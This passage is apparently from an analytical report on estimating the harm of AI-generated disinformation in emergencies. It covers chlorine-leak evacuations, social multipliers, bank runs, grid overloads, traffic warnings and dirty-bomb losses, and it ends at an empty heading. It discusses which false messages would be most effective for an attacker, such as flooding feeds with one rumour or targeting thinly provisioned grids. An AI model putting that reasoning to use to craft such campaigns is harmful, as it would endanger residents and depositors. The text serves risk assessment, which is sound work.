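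Differences in wealth or housing cannot easily explain that timing, because they do not change within a week. But nobody assigned the broadcast at random, and other commentators and politicians were also talking about the storm. We also cannot tell from a gap between two groups which of them changed its behaviour. Some likely Clinton voters may have left in reaction to Limbaugh. Scientific American reported only that the scepticism "may have been to blame".

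If the commentary caused the whole gap among likely Trump voters, it reduced evacuation from 45% to 34%. In the cut-off model used earlier, where people act once their willingness passes a certain level, this means it lowered willingness by about 0.29 standard deviations. The AI conversations in the first petition study raised willingness by about 0.4 standard deviations, if a fifth of people would have signed anyway. So a media campaign about a life-threatening storm may have had roughly as large an effect as a laboratory conversation about a petition.

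That comparison cannot give a crisis adjustment factor, because the Irma figure covers all likely Trump voters, whether or not they heard the doubts. If only half of them did, the effect among those who heard would be about 22 percentage points. But Limbaugh had a large audience that already trusted the programme and days for the message to spread, while an attacker who texts strangers during a gas leak has neither.

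The Irma case does show that doubt can affect what people do even when their own safety is at stake. It also shows an emergency message keeping people at home, whereas the attacker in the chlorine scenario wants them to leave. A message that discourages action may succeed more easily, since an undecided person who does nothing has already complied. This would be another reason to estimate separate factors for leaving and staying.

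### When most people are already leaving

A ceiling effect occurs when so many people would act anyway that a message has few left to influence. If 95% of residents would leave without the message, even the most persuasive one could add only five percentage points. In an emergency, a large share of people can leave anyway, including many whom officials never asked to go.

During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the governor of Pennsylvania advised pregnant women and families with pre-school children to leave if they lived within five miles of the plant. But WITF's *Could a Three Mile Island related mass evacuation happen today* (2019) says that people of all ages left. It also says that about 3 million of the 6.8 million people who fled Hurricane Irma, or 44%, lived outside the areas under an evacuation order.

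In other emergencies, many people stay. Florida ordered about 6.5 million people to evacuate before Hurricane Irma, and about 3.8 million of them (58%) did so, if the published totals are comparable. *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* (Karaye, Horney and colleagues, 2019) reports a Gulf Coast survey in which 35.9% of the 2,557 people affected by a hurricane in 2017 had evacuated. Rates like these leave plenty of room for a message to increase or reduce departures.

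The cut-off model roughly shows when the ceiling starts to matter. A push of 0.4 standard deviations raises departures from 50% to about 66%, but from 90% to only 95%. The opposite push would lower them from 90% to 81%. When nearly everyone is leaving, an attacker could therefore cause a bigger change by persuading people to stay than to leave. In the chlorine leak this would usually reduce the harm, but it could be deadly in the streets beside the plant, where officials have ordered an evacuation.

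Even the five-point increase may overstate what the attacker could achieve. The last 10% of residents are likely to include people without a car, people caring for someone who cannot travel and people who distrust all warnings. The bell curve wrongly represents them as just slightly less willing than everyone else.

### Estimating the crisis adjustment factor

We can separate the effect of the baseline from the effect of the crisis on persuasion itself. In the petition example, the push was 0.4 standard deviations from a baseline of 20%. Fear, uncertainty and haste might halve that push to 0.2, leave it unchanged or increase it by half to 0.6. The table gives the crisis adjustment factor for each case, depending on how many people would have left without the message.

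| Share who would leave anyway | Push halved | Push unchanged | Push increased by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

At a baseline of 90%, the factor is only 0.5 even if the crisis makes the message 50% stronger. At a baseline of 30%, it is slightly above 1 even if the crisis does not affect persuasion, because more people are close to leaving than were close to acting in the experiment. A forecaster who finds a large response in one emergency therefore cannot conclude that fear made people more persuadable, or that a calmer emergency would produce a smaller response.

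The three columns are assumptions, and the available studies differ too much from the real case to show which one fits. A short, false alert that looks official and arrives before any genuine advice might belong in the right-hand column. A long conversation with an unknown chatbot while the fire service broadcasts the opposite advice probably belongs in the left-hand one. Since both could happen in the same leak, an estimate should give each kind of message its own factor.

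The actions an attacker might want, such as leaving, staying, choosing a road or forwarding the warning to relatives, have different baselines, and official advice may cover only some of them. If officials have told people to stay indoors but haven't said which roads are open, a false order to leave contradicts their advice more directly than a false claim that a road is closed.

A forecaster who uses this table and then deducts for the ceiling counts it twice, because the baseline already accounts for it. The same caution applies to the earlier adjustment that converted the petition effect to a different baseline. When nothing is known about the baseline or what officials will say, the estimate should use a range of factors from below 1 to above 1. Applying a laboratory effect unchanged means using a factor of exactly 1, which is as much an assumption as any other number in the table.

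## How individual responses combine into crowd behaviour

Residents deciding whether to flee a chlorine leak also watch one another. A family that would have stayed indoors may leave when it sees the neighbours load their car, and its departure may then sway someone across the road. The social multiplier measures how much this influence adds to a message's effect. The chlorine example used an invented value of 1.5, and the true value depends on details of the crowd that an average treatment effect doesn't include.

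### When each departure prompts others

Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, use a simple linear model. Each person's action depends partly on their own circumstances and partly on the average action of the group. Let b be the amount by which each unit of average group action raises a member's own action. In a large group:

average action = average direct push + b × average action

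social multiplier = 1 / (1 − b)

Suppose messages persuade 600 residents to leave and each departure prompts a further 0.5 departures on average, so b is 0.5. The first 600 departures prompt 300 more, which prompt 150, then 75, and so on. The total approaches 1,200, so the multiplier is 2. The multiplier of 1.5 in the chlorine example corresponds to a b of one third. If a full road deters people from leaving, b is negative, and at −0.5 the multiplier is 0.67.

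| b | Social multiplier | Multiplier if b is 0.1 lower | Multiplier if b is 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 5 | No finite value |

When people influence each other weakly, a rough estimate of b is good enough. When b is around 0.8, an error of 0.1 either way means that 600 direct departures could become 2,000 or 6,000. A forecaster would need to know b to within 0.02 to get the multiplier right to within about 10%, and social scientists have rarely come close to that precision.

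Glaeser and colleagues tried to estimate multipliers by comparing individuals with groups. If people influence one another, a characteristic that makes individuals somewhat more likely to do something should make whole groups much more likely to do it. Dartmouth College assigns roommates more or less at random, which makes it a good place to test this. Students who had drunk beer in high school were 10.4 percentage points more likely to join a fraternity or sorority. Comparing dormitory floors, which had about eight students each, gave an equivalent figure of 14.5 points, and comparing whole dormitories gave 23.2 points. Dividing by 10.4 gives multipliers of 1.4 and 2.2. The same method found no multiplier for students' grades.

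The dormitory estimate is very imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15 to 61 points, so the data can't rule out a multiplier of five, or no influence among students. The estimated multipliers for crime were 1.7 for American counties, 2.8 for states and 8.2 for the whole country. Glaeser and colleagues doubt that social influence is so strong, because they predicted crime from the population's age structure, and other causes of crime may have changed at the same time. But they do expect multipliers to rise with the size of the group, since a larger group contains more of the people who influence each other. A multiplier measured on one street could therefore be too low for a city.

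### Thresholds

The linear model assumes that every extra departure has the same influence. In many situations, though, people act only once a certain number of others have, and that number is their threshold. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, treats a person's threshold as the point where the benefits of joining in begin to outweigh the drawbacks for them.

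Granovetter's best-known example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot alone, one has a threshold of 1, one of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join in. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody else would join. The riot would end with one participant, even though the average threshold would have risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

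The average shift in willingness therefore doesn't determine what a crowd will do. In the crowd where only one person riots, a message that lowered the thresholds of the 50 most reluctant people by ten each would reduce the average by five, but there would still be only one rioter. If a different message lowered a single threshold from 2 to 1, the average would fall by only 0.01, but all 100 people would riot. An experiment that reported only average effects would make the first message look more likely to cause a riot than the second.

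The social multiplier also differs sharply between the two crowds. In the crowd with one rioter, a message that directly persuades one more person to riot adds 99 rioters, so the multiplier is 99. In the original crowd, the same message adds nobody because everyone was going to riot anyway.

Real crowds are probably less sensitive to small differences in people's thresholds, meaning how many others must act before they do. People see only some of the others, their thresholds shift from minute to minute, and sometimes someone acts for an unrelated reason. If one resident drives off to collect a child from school, a neighbour who was waiting for a second departure may leave too. Such chance events make large cascades more likely in a crowd with a small gap in its thresholds, and make it harder to estimate how much a hostile message added.

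The two models are closely related because, in a threshold crowd, b depends on how many people have thresholds just above the number who have already acted. In Granovetter's original crowd, each new rioter triggers exactly one more, so b is 1. In another crowd, b could be 0.2 when few people have left and 1.5 when a third have. Data from past events can't easily settle which model applies, because, as Glaeser and Scheinkman show in *Non-Market Interactions*, a crowd with more than one possible stable outcome looks the same in the data as one with a large social multiplier. The two crowds could still respond very differently to a message twice as strong.

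### The logic of a bank run

Bank runs are the best-studied case of people acting because they expect others to act. A cyberattacker could try to start one by disrupting a bank's systems and sending customers false messages that their money is about to disappear.

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) explains why even a healthy bank can fail. Banks let customers withdraw at any time but put the money into long-term loans, which are worth less if the bank cashes them in early. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical example with 100 depositors who each put in $1. Each dollar the bank invests is worth $1 if it sells early and $2 if it waits. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and divides what is left among those who wait. Normally 25 people need their money early, and the other 75 get $1.81 each.

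payment for waiting = 2 × (100 − 1.28 × early withdrawals) / (100 − early withdrawals)

| Early withdrawals | Payment to each person who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 40 | $1.63 |
| 56 | $1.29 |
| 57 | $1.26 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | Nothing |

A depositor who expects 56 people to withdraw should wait, because waiting pays $1.29 and withdrawing pays $1.28, but at 57 withdrawing pays more. Either expectation, that the bank will survive or that there will be a run, comes true if everyone shares it. In this example the tipping point is so far above the normal 25 withdrawals that a few nervous customers can't start a run unless something also changes nearly everyone else's expectations at once.

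Diamond suggests that a newspaper story saying a bank is doing badly could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, since they might expect others to believe it. This makes it hard to predict runs from opinion experiments. A false message could cause a run without changing anyone's opinion of the bank, so long as people thought that others had seen the message and would act on it. An AI system's ability to fill every feed with the same rumour might then matter more than how convincing any one version is.

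The model also explains how to prevent runs. If the government guarantees deposits, a customer loses nothing by waiting and has no reason to care what others do. In the linear model, a fully trusted guarantee brings b close to zero. Most residents near a chemical leak have no equivalent guarantee, but they don't lose their chance of safety when a neighbour leaves first, unless the roads are filling up.

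### Twitter and Silicon Valley Bank

In March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 24 hours. Many were technology start-ups whose founders knew each other and talked on Twitter, where some discussed withdrawing their money. According to the IMF's *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs* (2024), a bank facing slow withdrawals can sell assets or find other funding, but fast withdrawals may cause it to fail before it can do either.

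Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) asked in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* whether Twitter made the crisis worse for other American banks. Banks that people had discussed heavily on Twitter before the run lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during it. They also lost more deposits that quarter if they had the usual weaknesses, such as a large share of uninsured deposits.

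These results are suggestive, but they don't provide a value for b. Hourly figures on withdrawals were not readily available, so Cookson and colleagues instead used falling share prices, which reflect the decisions of shareholders rather than depositors. Exposure to Twitter was also not randomly assigned across banks. A bank whose customers tweet a lot may also have customers who phone each other a lot, and those calls could have spread the alarm without Twitter.

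In the latest version of the study, the amount of attention amplified the risk of a run, particularly when users widely retweeted the posts, but negative tweets did not. This may be the most useful finding for AI persuasion. *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times* (Gam, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports a similar result for American banks between 2009 and 2022. When a bank's profits worsened, its less stable deposits responded 74% more strongly at the third of banks with the most Twitter attention than at the third with the least. Negative sentiment also had an effect, but the effect of attention was more than three times as large. Both results fit Diamond's argument that depositors react to what they think others have noticed.

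Attention made no difference to core deposits, which are mostly everyday accounts and insured savings. Ordinary households with insured accounts are therefore poor targets, and a forecast that applied the SVB experience to every bank customer would overestimate the response.

Gam and colleagues also cite research on a large Greek bank that does separate the two causes of withdrawal. It attributed two-thirds of withdrawals to the bank's worsening condition and the rest to people expecting others to run. If those two-thirds would have happened even without that expectation, the total was 1.5 times the direct response, which implies a b of about one third. This happens to match the invented figure for the chlorine leak, but it comes from a single bank and is weak evidence of how people would respond when fleeing gas.

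### An estimate of £1 million for £10 of adverts

In 2025, the research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper estimated how little it would cost to start a bank run in Britain with AI-made disinformation. They used AI to create false headlines and social media posts suggesting that customers' money was not safe and showed examples to 500 people. According to Tech Monitor, 33.6% said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2% somewhat likely. *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs, UK study shows* (2025), a Reuters report published by Cyprus Mail, gives the study's main estimate that £10 of adverts could shift as much as £1 million in deposits.

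The main calculation appears to be:

1,000 adverts × 40.5% who move their money × £8,267 average balance ≈ £3.35 million

The 40.5% is lower than the 60.8% who said they were likely to move their money, so the researchers evidently discounted the answers. Counting 80% of the "extremely likely" group and 50% of the "somewhat likely" group would produce 40.5%, but other weights would too. Sharing then raised the total to £10.7 million, which implies a social multiplier of about 3.2. ABA Banking Journal's *Study suggests AI-generated ‘fake news’ could harm banks* (2025) reports that roughly 80% of respondents said they were likely to share the content. If 800 of the 1,000 viewers shared it and the new viewers reacted in the same way, each sharer would have to reach nearly three new people to produce that multiplier.

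Treating 1,000 adverts as 1,000 attentive readers is probably the largest error. The survey's participants looked at the material because someone asked them to, whereas most people scroll past an advert. When Chen and colleagues offered people a dollar to talk to their chatbot, fewer than 1% of those their advert reached had a short conversation or longer. Reading a headline takes much less effort, but the share who read and absorb a bank advert is still likely to be far below 100%.

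The next step is to estimate how many of the people who say they are likely to move their money would do so. Telling a pollster takes no effort, and people may check the bank's website or ask a relative before acting, or forget about it. In the Californian vaccination trial, arguments that raised people's intentions had no detectable effect on what they did. The news reports also mention no control group. Some customers would say they were likely to move their money after reading about any bank, or after reading nothing, so the estimate should count only the increase above that baseline.

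Using the average balance is also a problem, because a few large accounts can raise it well above what a typical customer holds, and people who do move money might move only part of it. At the time of the survey, Britain's deposit guarantee covered £85,000 per person at each bank, about ten times the average balance in the calculation. Customers who knew this had much less reason to rush to withdraw their money than SVB's depositors did.

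Stated willingness to share is a weak basis for predicting how far a message will spread. Costello and colleagues found that AI conversations promoting a conspiracy theory produced no statistically significant increase in people's willingness to post in support of it. People might be more willing to warn their family about a bank, but some relatives may already have seen the advert, and as sharing continues, a growing proportion of the people it reaches will have seen it too.

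Modest changes to the inputs have a large combined effect. The figures in the last column are invented:

| Step | Survey's estimate | More cautious example |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive readers per 1,000 adverts | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extra share who move money | 40.5% | 5% |
| Amount each person moves | £8,267 | £4,000 |
| Deposits moved before sharing | £3.35 million | £20,000 |
| Effect of sharing | × 3.2 | × 1.5 |
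| Total | £10.7 million | £30,000 |

The totals differ by a factor of more than 350, though no single input changes by more than a factor of ten. At the original figure of £10 per £1 million moved, an advertiser could also move £1 billion for £10,000, which many people with a grudge against a bank could afford. If that were right, bank runs started by cheap adverts should be common.

Even an accurate estimate of deposits moved wouldn't measure harm. If customers transfer £10.7 million from one British bank to another, the banking system loses nothing, and a bank with £10 billion in deposits loses about 0.1% of them. The serious harm begins if those withdrawals set off others and the bank can't pay. Multiplying pounds per advert can't show when that would happen, because the calculation is linear and a run has a threshold. The survey shows that many people can imagine moving their money after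 reading such a story, but estimating the damage multiplier would require much more evidence.

### How warnings change as people pass them on

A social multiplier can also arise when a message becomes more alarming as people pass it on. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier tested this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), using groups of ten people. The first person in each group read about the benefits and harms of a controversial antibacterial chemical and told the second person about it, who told the third, and so on. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and different groups ended up with quite different versions. People passed on their views of the risk more reliably than the facts, because each person reshaped the message to fit what they already thought. In computer simulations of this process, small initial biases tended to become more extreme.

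Jagiello and Hills ran similar chains that began with balanced information. The messages contained more negative statements the further they travelled, especially on the topic that people dreaded more. Showing people the original information again partway along the chain did not remove the bias. People who knew more about the subject were less affected by the negative messages they received.

People dread gas leaks, so residents might well turn "some gas has escaped near the plant" into "the whole city has to get out". But this could happen to an official announcement too, and the resulting departures would then belong in the baseline. This may partly explain why so many people in Graniteville thought they had been ordered to leave. An attacker also gains less from an AI system's careful writing if residents soon replace the wording of every message with their own alarming version. Unlike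 retelling in these chains, forwarding a message on a phone sends an exact copy, so distortion probably matters more for phone calls and conversations on the street.

### What holds a crowd back

Official reassurance can interrupt the process if it arrives in time. *Bank Run, Interrupted* simulates depositors with a language model, checks their answers against those of real people and then lets withdrawals spread through an artificial network. The intention to withdraw fell substantially when the bank sent direct, personal messages with strong reassurance that it would survive. The simulation can't be used to estimate the social multiplier in a real run because, according to its online appendix, the influence of neighbours' withdrawals is preset at the same strength for every message.

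People receiving reassurance also watch each other. A private text saying the bank is safe does not show a depositor what everyone else has heard. If Diamond is right about expectations, the same message may work better as a public announcement, because everyone knows that others have seen it.

Saturation slows a cascade because each departure leaves fewer people to influence. Suppose each departure directly prompts an average of b further departures, where b is 0.8 while everyone is still at home and falls in proportion to the number who remain. Once half the residents have gone, b is 0.4 and the multiplier for further departures has dropped from 5 to about 1.7. A forecaster who kept using 5 could predict more departures than there are people.

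Visible calm also dampens a crowd's reaction, since people who see their neighbours carrying on as normal have a reason to do the same. Diamond suggests that a bank might want a large lobby or fast tellers, which would help keep a queue from forming where passers-by can see it. Calm is hard to see when people are sheltering from gas, because the residents who follow official advice are indoors with the windows shut, while every family that leaves drives past them. Residents might conclude that nearly everyone is leaving when only a tenth are. Banking apps have the opposite effect, because they hide withdrawals until customers start to talk about them.

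### Why trials on individuals miss the social multiplier

Even a large trial can't measure b directly if it uses the usual design, which randomly assigns individuals, so it doesn't remove the need for these models. In most AI persuasion experiments the participants never meet, so they can't influence each other, and the result contains only the direct effect.

Running the trial in a real community creates a different problem, which statisticians call interference: the treatment given to one participant changes the behaviour of another. Suppose researchers text a random half of a city, and that the text directly raises a person's chance of leaving by four percentage points. Residents in both halves see the extra departures and respond to them. The linear model gives these results:

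| b | Rise among people texted | Rise among people not texted | Effect the trial reports | Rise if everyone received the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points | 0 | 4 points | 4 points |
| 0.5 | 6 points | 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |
| 0.8 | 12 points | 8 points | 4 points | 20 points |
| 0.9 | 22 points | 18 points | 4 points | 40 points |

The trial's estimate is four points in every row because the neighbours' influence raises both groups equally and cancels out when researchers subtract one group's result from the other's. More participants would make this estimate more precise but would not help measure b. Measuring b would require a comparison with people the text could not have affected, even indirectly, which is why some trials randomise whole communities.

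A related weakness of data from past emergencies is that they may not show whether people influenced each other. If most families on a street leave within the same half hour, they may have copied each other, or they may have smelled the same gas, heard the same siren or had similar reasons to distrust the plant. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image move together without being able to tell which causes the other to move.

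We cannot work out b from the total rise in departures alone. Suppose departures on a street rise by 30 percentage points. The danger itself could have caused all 30 with b at zero, 15 with b at 0.5, or only six with b at 0.8. Glaeser and colleagues share Manski's pessimism about separating these explanations unless people's neighbours or circumstances are assigned at random, as roommates were at Dartmouth.

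A survey experiment can provide part of the answer by randomising what people hear about others. *Bank Run, Interrupted* presented a bank-run rumour to 1,200 Americans and told one randomly chosen group that a friend had already withdrawn money from their bank. Comparing that group with people who saw only the rumour measures how hearing about one friend's withdrawal affects stated intentions. To estimate b, a forecaster would still have to know how many friends each person hears from in a real run, whether the fifth has as much influence as the first, and how many of the people who say they would withdraw actually do.

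## From crowd behaviour to damage: power grids, traffic and a dirty bomb

After estimating how many extra people would act, a forecaster still has to estimate the harm their actions would cause. The chlorine example multiplied 900 extra departures by an average harm per departure, but this method fails if the extra cars jam a road that is nearly full. Power lines can also carry only so much load, and banks can meet only so many withdrawals. Economic losses raise a different problem because they can build up for years, so the total depends on when the forecaster stops counting.

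### False discounts and London's power grid

In *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid* (2020), Raman, AlShebli and colleagues estimated what would happen if false offers of cheap electricity led Londoners to use more power at the busiest time of day. They combined a survey with simulations of a social network and a power grid.

The survey had 5,124 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. According to the supplement by Raman and colleagues, they lived in five American cities and earned 50 cents each. They were asked to suppose they had received a message, and rated how likely they were to change their electricity use and to forward the message, from 0 ("never") to 10 ("definitely").

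The researchers did not know how these ratings would translate into behaviour, so they tried three rules. For a rating of x, the probability of acting was x/10, (x/10)² or (x/10)³. Someone who answered 5 would act with a probability of 50%, 25% or 12.5%. The second and third rules allow for people overstating their willingness, but under all three, anyone who answered 10 is certain to act.

Raman and colleagues then assigned these probabilities to members of simulated networks of one million people. They assumed that the false offer first reached 10%, 20% or 30% of the network and that each recipient considered forwarding it to one, two or three friends. The simulation stopped after one round of forwarding, because earlier research on a billion cases of online sharing found that most chains end by then. In some runs, each copy of the message had a separate chance of persuading the recipient.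 In others, people acted once enough friends had sent it, as in Granovetter's threshold model. Across the runs, between 3.2% and 26.8% of the whole network followed through.

That range depends heavily on the assumed reach and on the survey answers. When the offer first reached 30% of people, the follow-through rate was between 9.4% and 26.8%, so about 300 to 900 people acted for every 1,000 initial recipients. In the Californian vaccination trial, text reminders led about 11 extra people to act for every 1,000 texted. The comparison is rough, because getting vaccinated takes more effort than running a dishwasher at a different time. But at the same reach, a response as low as California's would give a follow-through rate of about 0.3%, a tenth of the lowest figure in the study.

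### Why spare capacity matters so much

The layout of London's distribution grid is not public, so Raman and colleagues inferred it from a road map, assuming that cables run beside roads. In the main version of their model, a line shuts off if its peak load rises more than 10% above normal, and everyone further along it loses power.

Suppose a line serves 100 homes that each use 2 kilowatts at the busiest time, or 200 kilowatts in total, and shuts off above 220 kilowatts. Each household that responds to the false offer uses another 1.5 kilowatts. If 13 households respond, they add 19.5 kilowatts and the line stays on. A fourteenth takes the load to 221 kilowatts, and all 100 homes lose power. An average harm per household would be too high for the first 13 and far too low for the fourteenth.

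The simulations show the same sensitivity across a city. The middle column of the table gives the share of consumers who lost power when 17% of people followed through and electric car ownership was 20%. The last column gives an invented example in which sabotage alone cuts power to 10% of consumers and the false offer then blacks out the stated share of the rest.

| Spare capacity on each line | Blacked out by the false offer | M if sabotage alone cuts off 10% |
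|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35.4% | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.9% | 1.5 |
| 20% | 1.4% | 1.1 |

People behave identically in all three rows, yet M ranges from barely above 1 to more than 4. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how persuasive a message was and how far it would spread would need data from the electricity company to estimate M. The original study includes no sabotage, so H₀ is zero and M is undefined. For an attack that consists only of messages, an assessor has to report the added harm instead.

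Uncertainty about behaviour also leads to even greater uncertainty about blackouts. With electric car ownership at 15%, the follow-through range of 9.4% to 26.8% produced blackouts for 5.6% to 100% of residents, so a less than threefold difference in follow-through led to an about 18-fold difference in blackouts. Investment in the grid can matter more than follow-through or car ownership. Raman and colleagues calculated that if engineers had prepared the grid in 2025 for the electric cars expected by 2030, fewer than 20% of residents would lose power even if everybody responded. If engineers had not upgraded the grid since 2020, the entire city would lose power if just 5% responded.

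For these figures, the researchers assumed a heavily loaded grid and did not measure how much spare capacity London's lines have. The model also counts each building as one household, although many London buildings contain several flats, and it leaves out any response by the electricity company. Raman and colleagues argue that extra generation would not help when the lines are overloaded, and that companies usually cut off homes before hospitals or businesses. The simulation also includes no public correction, so it is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

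### False traffic warnings in Chicago

Waniek, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Traffic networks are vulnerable to disinformation attacks*, took a similar approach to road traffic. They showed 3,301 people a text message about an accident and asked how likely they were to take another route. About 89% answered 6 or more out of 10, as did 97% of the 1,000 people who saw a picture of a road-closure sign. Another 1,000 people saw a message advertising a shop sale and were asked how likely they were to go there, and only 50% answered 6 or more.

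Most warnings about accidents are true, and taking another route is easy, so high scores for the first two messages are unsurprising. The scores are also not probabilities, since someone who answers 6 does not necessarily have a 60% chance of turning off the road. Waniek and colleagues recognised that people may overstate their willingness, so they ran their traffic model with a range of follow-through rates. This is better than feeding survey answers directly into a damage estimate, but the actual follow-through rate, the most important input, remains unknown. Both this study and the London one relied on what people said they would do in response to imaginary messages, and neither compared AI-written messages with human-written ones.

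The traffic model divides each lane into cells 7.5 metres long, each holding one vehicle. Every second, vehicles move forward if the cells ahead are empty and slow down if they are not. On a simulated day with more than 5 million journeys, the average trip took 22.6 minutes, close to the 23.2 minutes implied by a national survey of drivers. This suggests that the model represents normal traffic reasonably well, but it is weaker evidence that it would do so on a day when many people change their route at once.

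When 25% of drivers followed the false warnings, about 1,100 journeys took at least an hour longer than normal. At 75%, about 29,300 did. Tripling the share of drivers who followed the warnings multiplied the long delays by nearly 27, although they still affected fewer than 0.6% of journeys. At 50%, about 9.3% of drivers had a slower journey and 7.3% had a faster one, partly because diverted cars freed up space on their usual routes. Counting only the delays would therefore overstate the total harm.

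The simulation could overstate or understate the disruption. The false warnings lasted for 24 hours without correction, and drivers chose the shortest route by distance and kept to it even when it jammed. Real drivers have navigation apps and can see a queue ahead. However, the model starts from an ordinary weekday, while roads near a chemical plant may already be full of people leaving for other reasons.

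A simple queue shows why the existing traffic matters. Suppose the only road out of a district can carry 1,000 cars an hour, and N cars arrive at a steady rate over one hour. If N is 1,000 or less, nobody waits. Above that:

total delay in hours = N × (N / 1,000 − 1) / 2

Now suppose that hostile messages put another 100 cars on the road.

| Cars without the messages | Total delay without them | Total delay with 100 more cars | Added delay | M, measured by delay |
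|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 hours | 0 hours | 0 hours | No value |
| 1,100 | 55 hours | 120 hours | 65 hours | 2.2 |
| 1,500 | 375 hours | 480 hours | 105 hours | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 hours | 1,155 hours | 155 hours | 1.2 |

The messages add the most delay on the busiest road, but M is highest on the road that has only just passed its limit, because there was little delay there to begin with. Comparing the last three cases by M alone would rank them in the wrong order, so an assessor should report the added harm alongside M.

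The assessor also needs to convert delay into the chosen measure of harm. An hour's queue makes a commuter late, but an hour in a queue inside a chlorine cloud can cause serious injury, and the same queue a few streets upwind may cause none. Neither the Chicago simulation nor the formula includes the location of the danger.

### The dirty bomb model

A dirty bomb combines ordinary explosives with radioactive material. Giesecke and colleagues modelled one in Los Angeles's financial district because it would probably do limited physical damage but frighten people a great deal. Researchers therefore often cite their study for the idea that public reaction can cost far more than the attack itself.

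The 2010 working paper uses a government planning scenario with 180 deaths and 270 serious injuries, and assumes that officials close the affected district for 30 days. Businesses there produce about $16.8 billion of output a year, so a month's closure directly costs about $1.4 billion. The researchers put that loss into a model of the Los Angeles County economy with 436 industries, in which wages, prices and spending adjust to one another. Knock-on effects raise the cost of closure to $1.87 billion. Deaths and injuries add $27 million, for a total of about $1.9 billion in ordinary losses.

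They then estimated the behavioural loss, the part caused by changes in people's perceptions and choices. They assumed people would demand 0.25% more pay to work in the district, outside customers would pay 25% less for some goods and services, such as food and tourism, and investors would require higher returns.

In the year of the attack, these changes cost only $35 million, because existing buildings stay where they are and few people move away so quickly. Over the following years, investors put their money elsewhere, and the annual loss grows to $3.05 billion. Giesecke and colleagues supposed, for the sake of argument, that it would peak after five years and disappear after ten, rising and falling in straight lines. Adding up the years gives:

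total behavioural loss = 3 × event-year loss + 5 × peak-year loss

or 3 × $35 million + 5 × $3,049 million = $15.35 billion. Dividing by the ordinary losses gives the paper's ratio of 8.09. But the same model produces very different ratios over other periods:

| Period counted | Behavioural loss | Behavioural loss / ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the attack | $0.035 billion | 0.02 |
| Year of the attack and the next two | $1.9 billion | 1.0 |
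| Peak year alone | $3.05 billion | 1.6 |
| Year of the attack to the peak year | $9.3 billion | 4.9 |
| Full ten years | $15.35 billion | 8.1 |
| Full ten years, with future losses discounted by 5% a year | $12.1 billion | 6.4 |

In this one model, public reaction adds 2% to the ordinary losses or more than 800%, depending on the time window. If the fear took 20 years to fade instead of ten, with the same peak, the ratio would be about 16. Any such figure should be given with its time window and compared only with figures for a similar period. The first row may be the most relevant to an attacker who wants immediate disruption, but it is probably the least relevant to a city treasurer.

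### One assumption about property prices

About $2.94 billion of the $3.05 billion peak-year loss comes from investors demanding higher returns. Giesecke and colleagues had no direct evidence on how investors would react to a dirty bomb, so they looked at property prices near other hazards. One study had found that commercial property near urban waste sites lost 36% of its value. Other research found that house prices rose by 0.7% to 4.7% after hazardous waste sites were cleaned up, but could not rule out no change. Giesecke's team chose 15% from this range of 0% to 36% because it was a rough midpoint and close to the fall in house prices after an unexplained cluster of childhood leukaemia.

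They used Tobin's Q, the market value of an asset divided by its replacement cost, to convert the price fall into a change in returns. If Q starts at 1.25, a 15% fall in market value lowers it by about 0.19. Their formula multiplies the fall in Q by about 0.13, so the return investors require before they will put money into the district rises by 2.4 percentage points. That is an increase of about 20% on a normal return of 12%.

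If the investors' part of the loss rises in proportion to the fall in property prices and nothing else changes, the ten-year ratio could be almost anything from negligible to enormous:

| Assumed fall in property prices | Ten-year behavioural loss | Behavioural loss / ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.6 billion | 0.3 |
| 4.7% | $5.2 billion | 2.7 |
| 15% | $15.35 billion | 8.1 |
| 36% | $36 billion | 19 |

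This scaling is approximate because the full model is not exactly linear, but it is accurate enough to show that a ratio of 8 depends on one judgement about which past hazard a dirty bomb most resembles.

The ordinary losses in the denominator are uncertain too. The model measures harm by economic output, so the 180 deaths count only as lost work and reduce output by $5 million. Valuing each death at $10 million instead would add about $1.8 billion to the ordinary losses and lower the ratio from 8.1 to about 4.2. The model also leaves out the possibility that firms would work from other offices while the district was closed. After the September 2001 attacks, relocation cut the potential direct losses of businesses around the World Trade Center from $43 billion to $12 billion, according to Rose and Blomberg (2011), in *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks*. The same proportional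 reduction in Los Angeles would raise the ratio to about 29 if the behavioural loss stayed the same, even though people would be no more frightened.

Gains elsewhere would also offset much of the behavioural loss. Investors who avoid Los Angeles may build in San Diego, and tourists may visit another city. The model counts this as a loss because it measures the county's economy, but the country as a whole would lose much less. A forecaster should not add a regional figure like this to national estimates of the damage.

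### Replacing assumptions with a survey

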